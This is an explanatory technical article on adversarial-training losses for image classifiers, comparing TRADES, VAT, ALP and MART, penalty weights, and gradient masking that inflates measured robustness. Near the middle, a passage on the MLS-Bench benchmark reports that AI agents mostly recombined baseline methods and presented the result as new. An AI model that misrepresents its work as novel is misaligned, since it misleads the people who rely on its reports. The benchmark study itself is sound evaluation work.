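The label term rewards correct predictions, while the gap penalty rewards predictions that change little under attack, even if they are wrong. The result of training therefore depends on which inputs the label term covers and how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to that term.

### Where the label enters the loss

VAT and TRADES apply cross-entropy only to the clean input, so all of the robustness has to come from the penalty. Cross-entropy pulls p(x) towards the label, and the penalty pulls p(x') towards p(x). The KL penalty equals the cross-entropy on x' with p(x) in place of the label, minus the entropy of p(x). If p(x) gives the correct class a probability of 1, its entropy is zero and the penalty equals the ordinary cross-entropy on x'. When the clean prediction is confident and correct, TRADES with a penalty weight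 of 6 is therefore close to training on CE(x) + 6 · CE(x').

If the network is instead certain that a photograph of a cat shows a dog, KL equals the cross-entropy on x' with the label "dog". The penalty then trains the network to classify the surrounding images as dogs too. Only the cross-entropy on x trains it to answer "cat".

ALP applies cross-entropy to both x and x', so the cross-entropy at x' and the logit penalty both train robustness.

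### Fragile and right, or stable and wrong

The cat example shows how the losses rank different mistakes. The logits (2, 1, 0) predict "cat" and (1, 2, 0) predict "dog". The table gives the total loss for three combinations of clean and adversarial predictions, assuming every method uses the same x'.

| Loss | Right on x and x' | Right on x only | Wrong on x and x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 0.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
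| VAT or TRADES, weight 1 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 1.41 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 0.41 | 2.93 | 1.41 |
| ALP, weight 0.5 | 0.82 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| ALP, weight 1 | 0.82 | 3.82 | 2.82 |

Every loss is lowest when the clean and adversarial predictions are both right. The losses differ when the network can't achieve that, perhaps because the image is unusual or the network is too small. With a weight of 1, the TRADES loss is lower for a correct clean prediction that an attack can overturn than for a wrong prediction that stays the same under attack. This order is reversed with a weight of 6. The two losses are equal at a weight of about 2.4, where the extra penalty for the fragile prediction equals the extra cross-entropy for the wrong one.

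An image counts as a robust error if the model misclassifies it or if an attack can change its correct prediction. A heavy penalty can replace a correct prediction that an attack could change with a wrong prediction that stays the same under attack. This lowers natural accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

ALP can also favour the stable mistake, as it does here at any weight above 0.5. But its loss is 2.0 higher when the model is wrong on both inputs than when it is right on both, compared with 1.0 higher in TRADES, so ALP pushes the model harder towards the correct class.

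Training can still correct a stable mistake if the changes that help at x also help at x'. When the clean and adversarial outputs are equal, the gradient of KL is zero, but the clean cross-entropy still raises the logit for the correct label, "cat". As the clean prediction improves, a gap opens and the penalty starts to counteract the improvement.

### MART and other per-example weights

Wang and colleagues addressed this problem in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020). They found that misclassified clean examples strongly affect a network's final robustness. The loss that training applied to these examples mattered a great deal, while the attack used to perturb them mattered little. Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), uses this loss:

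MART: BCE(x') + λ · KL(p(x)‖p(x')) · (1 − p_y(x))

BCE(x') = −log p_y(x') − log(1 − largest wrong-class probability on x')

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the ordinary cross-entropy on x' plus a term that penalises a high probability for any wrong class. MART finds x' with PGD on the label loss and has no separate cross-entropy term on x.

The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives each example its own penalty weight. It is 0.01 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 99% on the clean input, and 0.95 when that probability is 5%. The penalty therefore concentrates on clean inputs that the network misclassifies or barely gets right.

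MART favours stable mistakes over fragile correct predictions less than TRADES does, but it still favours them. In the cat example with λ = 5, MART's loss is 0.69 when both predictions are right, 3.21 when only the clean one is right and 2.50 when both are wrong. The loss for the stable mistake is 0.70 lower than for the fragile correct prediction, compared with 1.52 lower for TRADES with a weight of 6. The difference in loss between being wrong on both and right on both is 1.8 for MART, up from 1.0 for TRADES.

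MART multiplies the KL penalty by 1 − p_y(x), which concentrates it on misclassified inputs. KL contains no label, so on these inputs it can pull the prediction at x' towards a wrong answer. The BCE term limits this by supplying the correct label at x'. The search for x' also maximises the label loss, so the prediction at x' is usually even more wrong than the one at x, and pulling it towards p(x) still reduces the error. If the gradient also passes through the factor 1 − p_y(x), training can lower the penalty by raising the correct class's probability on the clean input.

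Later methods weight examples by other signs of difficulty. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives more weight to inputs whose predictions change after fewer PGD steps. An input that the network already misclassifies needs no steps, so it gets the most weight. The step count depends on the step size and the attack, whereas MART's factor varies smoothly with the clean prediction.

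### What TRADES gains and loses as its weight rises

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten penalty weights between 0.1 and 5. They used an L∞ budget of 0.031 and measured robust accuracy with 20 PGD steps of size 0.003. The table shows eight of the ten weights. Boundary error is natural accuracy minus robust accuracy. The last column is the gain in robust accuracy from the row above divided by the loss in natural accuracy.

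| 1/λ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Robust points gained per natural point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% | 0.6 |
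| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% | 0.3 |

Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.15 points and lowers natural accuracy by 4.30, or 4.2 points gained for each point lost. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 5.96 points and lowers natural accuracy by 5.29, or 1.1 points gained for each point lost. The last increase, from 4 to 5, adds only 0.39 points of robust accuracy, which is about the size of the variation Zhang and colleagues report between runs.

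The penalty reduces boundary error throughout the sweep. As the penalty weight rises from 4 to 5, boundary error falls by 1.57 points, but natural error rises by 1.18, which cancels three quarters of the improvement. We would expect this if some images that the model had classified correctly, but not robustly, were becoming consistently misclassified, though we can't tell from the totals whether the same images are involved.

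The best weight depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker perturbs a share a of the inputs and leaves the others clean. Overall accuracy is then

(1 − a) × natural accuracy + a × robust accuracy

By this measure, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 is worthwhile if the attacker perturbs more than 19% of inputs. The threshold is 47% for raising it from 1 to 5, and 75% for raising it from 4 to 5. Someone who cares only about the worst case would choose the largest weight in the table, even though the last increases help little.

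These are PGD results from 2019, before AutoAttack existed, so the robust accuracies are probably too high. A stronger attack could also change the exchange rates if it lowered some rows more than others. The rates also depend on the network. In the main TRADES experiments, a wider network gained about two points of robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy it lost when the penalty weight rose from 1 to 6.

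On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, robustness costs far less. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the easier task.

| 1/λ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% |

Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 3.66 points and lowers natural accuracy by 0.13 points, a gain of 28 points for each point lost. From 1 to 5, the gain is 7.5 points for each point lost. These ratios are rough because each drop in natural accuracy amounts to only 12 or 13 test images.

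Zhang and colleagues recommend a weight between 1 and 10 and describe TRADES as not very sensitive to the choice. This description fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where raising the weight from 1 to 5 changes both clean and adversarial accuracy by more than five points. Their sweep stops at 5, so they didn't test the upper half of the recommended range.

### Very large weights

As the penalty weight grows, training prioritises removing the gap between clean and adversarial outputs. The simplest way for a model to remove it is to return the same probabilities for every input. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1. Its cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, and its natural and robust accuracies are both 10%.

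Suppose a useful network has an average cross-entropy of 0.5 and an average KL gap of 0.1. Once the penalty weight passes 18, its TRADES loss exceeds the constant network's loss of 2.30, although training may find a compromise between the two with a lower loss than either.

When the classes are well separated, unlike the stripes, the network can have no gap without giving a constant output, because its prediction can change in the empty space between classes. How much a large penalty weight reduces accuracy on real images therefore depends on whether the network can learn sharp changes between classes that generalise to new images.

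### Why VAT tunes ε and fixes α

VAT has two controls over the strength of its penalty, the weight α and the L2 budget ε. For small ε, the largest KL gap is about ½ε²λ₁(x), with λ₁ the top eigenvalue of H, so the loss is approximately

average CE(x) + ½ · α · ε² · average λ₁(x)

Only the product αε² matters here, so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α. Tuning either one is enough.

In the logistic model with weights (3, 1) and a clean probability of 0.5, doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the worst-case KL from 0.0124 to 0.0492, almost exactly fourfold. This scaling fails at larger ε, where doubling from 1 to 2 raises the KL from 0.93 to 2.47, a factor of only 2.7. Increasing ε also tests the network's output farther from x, which changing α cannot do.

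Miyato and colleagues varied α on MNIST with ε fixed at 1, 2 and 3, and found that α = 1 worked best. They then kept α at 1 for their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε. They advise searching over both α and ε when ε is fairly large.

The small-ε argument in the VAT paper gives limited support for the settings used there. The best ε on MNIST was 2, and on CIFAR-10 the best ε produced images "on the verge of total corruption". Neither is obviously small enough for the quadratic formula to hold. The better support for fixing α is that it worked in practice, including on datasets where α had not been tuned.

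Raising ε eventually hurts performance. Miyato and colleagues observed that VAT then over-regularises, smoothing the network's output over images so distorted that they no longer look natural. At a well-chosen strength, however, the penalty can improve natural accuracy. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, VAT reduced test error from 6.67% to 5.81%. Natural accuracy fell in the TRADES sweep, but adding a KL gap to clean cross-entropy does not always have that effect. The result also depends on the perturbation budget, the search for the perturbation and how much overfitting there is to correct.

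### The useful range for ALP

On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues found that the weight mattered little between about 0.2 and 1, and they chose 1. On SVHN, most values from 0.5 to 1 worked, and they chose 0.5. With weights above 2 on SVHN, ALP performed only about as well as their baseline of adversarial training on clean and perturbed images. At the chosen weights, natural accuracy was within one percentage point of the baseline's on both datasets.

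The adversarial label term may explain why a poorly chosen weight did so little harm in ALP. If the penalty stops helping, ALP still trains on the correct labels at both x and x', whereas TRADES uses the label only at x and depends on the penalty for robustness.

The gradient of the squared L2 penalty has no upper limit, which may explain why large weights stop helping. At λ = 2, a change of only 0.25 in one logit produces a gradient component of 1, the most that a cross-entropy term can produce. The penalty then pushes training strongly towards removing small differences between clean and adversarial logits, even when they don't affect the predicted class.

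### Why equal weights don't mean equal strength

Even with a weight of 1, which Kannan and colleagues describe as weighting the logit penalty and the cross-entropy equally, the two terms can differ greatly in size. When confident logits change from (8, 0, 0) to (7, 1, 0), ALP's two cross-entropies add up to about 0.004, while its squared L2 penalty is 2, about 500 times as large. For the same change, VAT's cross-entropy is about 0.0007 and its KL penalty is about 0.0017, only two and a half times as large.

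Implementation details can change the penalty's strength as much as the weight does. Averaging the squared logit differences over classes instead of summing them makes the penalty 10 times weaker on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times weaker on ImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues restate ALP in different notation, which adds to the confusion. They weight the adversarial label term by α and the clean one by 1 − α, and they divide the penalty by λ. With α = ½, doubling their whole loss gives both cross-entropies full weight and the penalty a coefficient of 2/λ. A weight of 0.5 in the original notation then corresponds to λ = 4, ignoring the fact that their version doesn't square the L2 distance. Their α is also unrelated to the α in VAT.

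A stronger attack or a larger perturbation budget ε widens the gap between clean and adversarial outputs, so the same weight produces a larger penalty. A fair comparison would therefore tune each method's weight separately and plot robust accuracy against natural accuracy over the full range of weights.

### Current settings and attempts by AI agents

The TRADES weight of 6 from 2019 is still in use, for example in *SORA* (2026). Liu and Ojha used much larger weights for other KL penalties, which shows that the number doesn't carry over to them.

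*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can invent better machine-learning methods. One of its 140 tasks asks an agent for a training procedure that improves accuracy under L∞ attacks while preserving clean accuracy. The agent receives working code for ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, TRADES, MART, and TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The task tests each proposal on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 with two networks, and on CIFAR-100.

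The instructions exclude hyperparameter tuning as a contribution, so changing 1/λ from 6 to 5 would not count as a new method. In the main experiments, an agent could take up to 20 actions and run three tests before submitting. For each metric, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The benchmark then takes a geometric mean across the test settings, so a large gain on MNIST can't make up for failure on CIFAR-100.

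The table shows average scores for the eight tasks on trustworthy learning, which also cover attacks, privacy and removing training data from a model.

| System | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human baselines | – | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 26.2 |

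No agent matched the human baselines on average, although all five improved after seeing test results. The average covers eight tasks, so it can't show how well any agent did on adversarial training alone. The human score is below 50 because different baselines can win on different metrics or settings, as expected when clean and robust accuracy conflict.

Expert reviewers of submissions from across the benchmark found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new. Novel components were rare and usually came without a reason why they should help. Lyu and colleagues also found that agents whose code resembled stronger baselines tended to score higher, most clearly for DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GPT-5.4. Adding a term to a loss like TRADES, or changing a weight, can move a network along the same trade-off, so higher robust accuracy alone would not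 show that an agent had found a better method. The method would also have to match the natural accuracy of a well-tuned TRADES at the same robustness.

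## How a gap penalty can make attacks fail without making the model robust

A network can do well under attack even though adversarial inputs exist within the budget, if the attack fails to find them. Researchers call this gradient masking when the cause is a distorted loss surface whose gradients mislead the search. Gap penalties can encourage masking because they compare the clean output only with the output at the x' that the training search reaches. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making that search fail.

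Masking was already a known problem when ALP appeared in March 2018. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that several defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference were found soon after acceptance to depend on it.

### What ALP appeared to achieve

Kannan and colleagues compared ALP with their baseline, adversarial training on both clean and perturbed images. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the network.

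| Dataset and L∞ budget | Baseline, natural | ALP, natural | Baseline, attacked | ALP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | – | – | 3.9% | 27.9% |

ALP raised accuracy by about three points on MNIST and SVHN, and to seven times the baseline on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures are the lowest accuracies across eight targeted attacks, half of which took a single gradient step. The longest attack took ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so it could move a pixel by at most 20/255. That is enough to move a pixel from its clean value to the edge of the allowed range, but not from one edge to the other, a distance of 32/255.

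ALP also raised ImageNet accuracy from 36.5% to 46.7% against perturbations computed on a different network. These attacks don't use the tested network's gradients, so masking can't easily explain the gain. But they are much weaker than attacks with full knowledge of the network, so the gain is little help in judging whether the 27.9% reflects real robustness.

### The re-evaluation on ImageNet

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (July 2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 significantly lowered the network's accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

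Under a targeted attack with the same budget of 16/255 and randomly chosen target classes, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned the target class to 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced its accuracy to 0.1%.

The ALP team acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that the numbers in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released. The paper does describe training a different network on ImageNet, an Inception network, while Engstrom and colleagues tested a residual network, another common design for image classification.

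*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) pointed out a more important difference. The network that failed was trained with a label term only on clean inputs, and with adversarial inputs only in the logit penalty. Kannan's team mainly recommended ALP with a label term on both. Without the adversarial label term, all of the network's robustness had to come from the penalty.

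The 0.6% accuracy therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but it does not strictly disprove the paper's 27.9%. However, the evidence for the 27.9% comes from attacks of at most ten steps, and the results on the released network show that short attacks can greatly overstate robustness.

### A wider test of logit penalties

Mosbach and colleagues trained their own networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with and without ALP. They searched a grid of step sizes and step counts for the settings that made PGD strongest, then repeated the attack from many random starting points, up to 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. An image counted as correctly classified only if the network got it right in every run. They measured each accuracy on 1,000 test images.

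They also tested two methods from the ALP paper that need less computation because they don't use adversarial inputs in training. Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. Kannan and colleagues had included it as a control to see how much of ALP's benefit depended on pairing an image with its own adversarial version, and were surprised when it seemed to give high robustness. They suspected that the penalty worked by making the logits smaller, so they also tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly. Both methods add Gaussian noise to the training images.

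In the table, half-adversarial training is the ALP team's baseline, which uses equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs in the label term. Full adversarial training uses only adversarial inputs. The budget is 0.3 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it is 16/255, twice the usual size. The default attack starts from a single point and takes 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
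|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Clean label term with ALP | 96.0% | 88.9% | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half-adversarial | 95.6% | 88.2% | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half-adversarial with ALP | 97.2% | 89.9% | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Full adversarial | 95.2% | 88.0% | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
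| Full adversarial with ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing's adversarial accuracy on MNIST fell from 70.6% under the default attack to 5.0% under a stronger one, so nearly all of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the default attack. The accuracy of clean logit pairing fell almost as far.

ALP did much better on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with a clean label term and ALP had 10.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.3% for half-adversarial training. That is a difference of 34 images out of 1,000, and natural accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Adding ALP to half-adversarial training gave a similar gain on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on MNIST.

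With full adversarial training, the stronger attack reversed the result. Under default PGD, ALP seemed to raise accuracy by 1.4 points on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10, but under the strongest PGD it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

The Tiny ImageNet networks in the next table were all trained on attacks that targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, and tested on attacks that targeted a random class. Kannan's team trained the released network on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on Tiny ImageNet.

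| Training | Natural | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean label term with ALP | 53.5% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Released ALP network | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half-adversarial | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half-adversarial with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Full adversarial | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Full adversarial with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released network looked like the most robust of the six under the default attack but was the second least robust under the strongest one. Adding ALP to full adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy by 0.2 points, or two images, and lowered natural accuracy by 4.2 points. Adding it to half-adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy by 4.1 points and lowered natural accuracy by 1.1, but the resulting network was still less robust than the one trained with full adversarial training without ALP.

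These experiments explain much of the disagreement about ALP. When the label loss was applied only to clean inputs, the logit penalty gave real resistance on MNIST and some on CIFAR-10, but almost none on Tiny ImageNet. The failure on ImageNet doesn't show that ALP fails everywhere. Summers and Dinneen made the same point in defending its results on small datasets. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that ALP may add some robustness to adversarial training, but much less than the original paper claimed, and that a stronger attack could remove even that gain.

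### Bending the loss surface around the clean input

A one-dimensional example shows how training can lower a gap penalty without making the network much more robust. Let the perturbation r lie between −1 and 1, and suppose only its size matters. On the clean input, the correct class's logit is 4 higher than its rival's. In network A, this lead falls linearly to −1 at the edge of the budget, so the predicted class changes at a distance of 0.8. In network B, the lead falls to 3.7 at a distance of 0.15, returns to 4 at 0.3 and then falls to −1 at the edge. Its predicted class changes at 0.86.

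Suppose the training attack starts at 0.01 and takes ten steps of 0.1. On network A it reaches the edge, and the squared change in the lead is 25. On network B it moves to 0.11 and then 0.21, where the gradient points back towards the dip, so it alternates between these two points for the remaining steps. It ends with a lead of 3.82 and a squared change of about 0.03. A penalty on this change is hundreds of times smaller for B, although B is almost as easy to fool.

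An attack with more steps of the same size would stay trapped, but one with steps of 0.4 would jump over the dip and reach the edge in three steps. An attack that started beyond 0.3 would also reach the edge. This is why the step-size grid and the random restarts mattered so much in the tests of logit squeezing. In an image with thousands of pixels, only a tiny share of starting points may lead to an adversarial input.

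Plots of the loss around real images show similar shapes. Engstrom and colleagues varied test images along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. The ALP network's loss around these images was sometimes unusually low and its surface "bumpier" than an ordinary network's. Attacks needed more steps to converge on the ALP network, but at a budget of 16/255 they reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy.

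Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima in the loss around the inputs of networks trained with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. They also ran PGD from 10,000 starting points on individual MNIST images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a final loss above 2.30. A loss above this threshold (−ln 0.1) means the correct class has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability.

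The plots alone can't prove masking, because each shows only two directions out of hundreds or thousands. On MNIST, the network trained with a clean label term and ALP also had a local maximum in the loss at the clean input, yet it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. The strongest evidence for masking is that better attacks found the adversarial inputs.

Masking doesn't require a gap penalty. The label loss at x' depends on the same search, so PGD adversarial training can also lower its loss by bending the surface. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured this directly. They compared the loss at a perturbed input with the value that the gradient at x predicts:

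γ = max over r within the budget of | loss(x + r) − loss(x) − r·∇loss(x) |

A straight surface has γ = 0. In the example above, network B's lead initially falls at a rate of 2, which predicts a lead of 2 at the edge, but the true lead there is −1. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with one or two PGD steps had γ around 10, and strong attacks reduced their accuracy to 0%. Networks trained with four or more steps had γ around 0.1.

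Training with short attack searches becomes riskier as the perturbation budget grows. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM, the one-step method, had 61.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, but 0.00% at 8/255. Natural accuracy at 8/255 was still 84.89%.

Summers and Dinneen note that when a multi-step attack always starts at the clean input, a network can easily become robust only at the training points, so they regard the random start in PGD as critical.

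### Targeted training is a separate weakness

Engstrom and colleagues also objected that ALP trains partly on clean images, whereas the min-max objective of Madry and colleagues uses only the worst x'. This objection can't be decisive, because TRADES computes its whole label term on clean inputs and has held up far better.

Their objection to targeted training is more serious, because a targeted search can miss mistakes that are easier to cause. These would be ordinary adversarial inputs on a smooth loss surface, which an untargeted attack would find without special effort. Masking instead hides adversarial inputs from the attack meant to find them.

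Targeted training can't explain the whole collapse on ImageNet. Engstrom's team used targeted attacks, as the ALP paper had, and saw a large drop after changing only the number of steps. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing also produced masking, even though they use no attacks during training.

But the choice of training attack does matter, as Mosbach's team confirmed on Tiny ImageNet. These are their results under attacks with random target classes:

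| Training | Natural | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-adversarial, targeted | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half-adversarial, untargeted | 54.7% | 23.1% | 17.9% |
| Half-adversarial with ALP, targeted | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Half-adversarial with ALP, untargeted | 37.4% | 26.1% | 20.1% |

Without ALP, untargeted training gave nearly twice the accuracy of targeted training under the strongest attack, and higher natural accuracy. Under the default attack, targeted training did slightly better. Accuracy fell by 15.7 points between the default and the strongest attack after targeted training, but by only 5.2 points after untargeted training. Targeted training may therefore also distort the loss surface more, although the networks differ in natural accuracy too.

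Untargeted training was not always better than targeted training. With full adversarial training, it gave 19.6% natural accuracy and 12.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 41.2% and 16.3% for targeted training.

### Small logits do not guarantee robustness

After these tests, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) still argued in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that logit squeezing or label smoothing, combined with Gaussian noise, could replace adversarial training. They reported about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under multi-step attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. Their method did not compute any adversarial inputs during training.

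Their explanation starts from a linear approximation. If the correct class y leads class j by z_y − z_j, the smallest L∞ perturbation that removes the lead is

(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

where the gradients are with respect to the pixels. Dividing every logit by ten divides both the lead and the gradients by ten, so the required perturbation stays the same. Smaller logits help only if the gradients shrink more than the lead does. Shafahi and colleagues found that this happens in adversarial training, and that squeezing or smoothing can reproduce the effect when training also uses noise. On MNIST, a network with strong squeezing and no noise had 0.00% accuracy under 40-step PGD.

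The formula uses gradients at the clean input, so it can miss what happens farther away. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, it predicted 54.97% accuracy, and accuracy under attack was 56.22%. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, it predicted 56.73%, and accuracy under attack was 95.25%. If the surface were flat near x and steep farther out, the formula would make the opposite error and predict too high an accuracy.

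Shafahi's team checked for masking with very large budgets and random restarts. But one of their MNIST networks closely matches the squeezing network that failed in Mosbach's tests. Both used a squeezing weight of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under 40-step PGD, Shafahi's network scored 72.44% and the one Mosbach tested scored 70.6%. The network Mosbach tested fell to 5.0% under a stronger attack, so the 72.44% is weak evidence of robustness.

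*Square Attack* (2019) confirmed that failure without using gradients. The attack tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that increase the loss. A single run, with up to 20,000 queries per image, reduced the accuracy of Mosbach's squeezing network on MNIST to 2.6%, lower than PGD did with 10,000 restarts. It reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with clean logit pairing to 6.1% on MNIST and 0.2% on CIFAR-10. These tests did not include Shafahi's own networks.

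### Is TRADES exempt?

TRADES also depends on a short search for x', so it could fail in the same way. It usually takes ten steps, and four were enough for a nearly straight surface in Qin's experiments. But those experiments used the label loss, while TRADES searches on the KL gap, starting from a point very close to x, where the gap's gradient is almost zero.

Qin and colleagues trained several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and tested them with increasingly strong attacks at a budget of 8/255. The weak attack takes 20 steps, and the strongest runs a separate search towards each wrong class. Their method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), adds γ and a penalty on the gradient to the clean label loss, so it directly discourages a curved loss surface.

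| Training | Natural | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Accuracy fell by 8.0 points between the weakest and the strongest attack for PGD adversarial training, and by 2.2 for TRADES. PGD adversarial training was five points ahead under the weakest attack, but TRADES was slightly ahead under the strongest. Here the gap penalty seems to have made the network easier to evaluate correctly, whereas with ALP on ImageNet it made correct evaluation harder.

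Other tests of published TRADES networks found similarly small differences between attacks. Across the attacks compared in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy ranged from 53.08% to 55.21%. The range was wider, from 39.76% to 48.69%, for a network trained with MMA, a defence that adapts the size of the perturbation to each image. On the MNIST network from the TRADES paper, *Square Attack* lowered robust accuracy to 92.58%, less than a point below the 93.33% achieved by the strongest earlier attack.

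These results concern particular networks, and a new training run can turn out differently. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some TRADES training runs produce networks whose accuracy is far higher under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Their accuracy under PGD is also higher than under Square Attack.

The problem is more common with small batches, high learning rates, low values of 1/λ and datasets with many classes, such as CIFAR-100. The effect of 1/λ is surprising, because a heavier penalty would seem more likely to make training distort the loss surface. The problem was rare in the study at the common setting of 1/λ = 6. The robust accuracies at the low end of Zhang and colleagues' sweep of penalty weights are therefore the least certain.

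The study attributes the overestimation to gradient masking. One of its main diagnostic tools is the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much more an attack could gain if the surface were straight from x' onwards. With g as the gradient of the attack's loss at x', and an L∞ budget,

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x' − x)·g

FOSC is zero when the search has reached a maximum within the budget. In the one-dimensional example, taking the negative lead as the loss, FOSC is 0 for network A, where the search ends at the edge. For network B, where the search is stuck at 0.21 with a gradient of −2, FOSC is 2 + 0.42 = 2.42. A high value is therefore a sign that the training search is failing, and computing it requires only a gradient at x', not a separate strong attack.

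Some affected runs recovered without intervention, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack closed again. This suggested a remedy of adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs whenever FOSC rises above a threshold. Choosing more stable settings or retraining can also help. Adversarial weight perturbation did not prevent the problem.

Replacing the KL search with a search on the label loss removed the problem but lost some natural accuracy. This suggests that the KL search is the weak part of TRADES.

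### Checks that expose masking

A model's accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. Formal proofs can give a lower limit, but Mosbach and colleagues noted in 2018 that proof methods did not scale to ImageNet. Evaluators therefore look for signs that an attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness.

Accuracy under attack should stop falling well before the attack runs out of steps. Going from 20 to 100 steps would have revealed a problem in the released ALP network. The step size also needs testing, because an attack with small steps can stay stuck however many it takes. The default MNIST attack moves a pixel by at most 0.4 in 40 steps, but the allowed range is 0.6 wide. Mosbach's strongest setting used steps of about 0.2, large enough to cross that range in four steps.

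Suppose one random start in 1,000 leads an attack to an adversarial input. A single run will almost certainly miss it, 100 runs will find it only about 10% of the time, and 10,000 runs are practically certain to find it. If measured accuracy keeps falling as the number of restarts grows, the last figure still overstates the model's accuracy under attack.

Attacks that maximise cross-entropy can fail when the network is confident, because the gradient can become very small. Qin and colleagues instead maximised the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, and found that this gave lower accuracies. Running several similar attacks on the same loss adds little, since they can all fail for the same reason.

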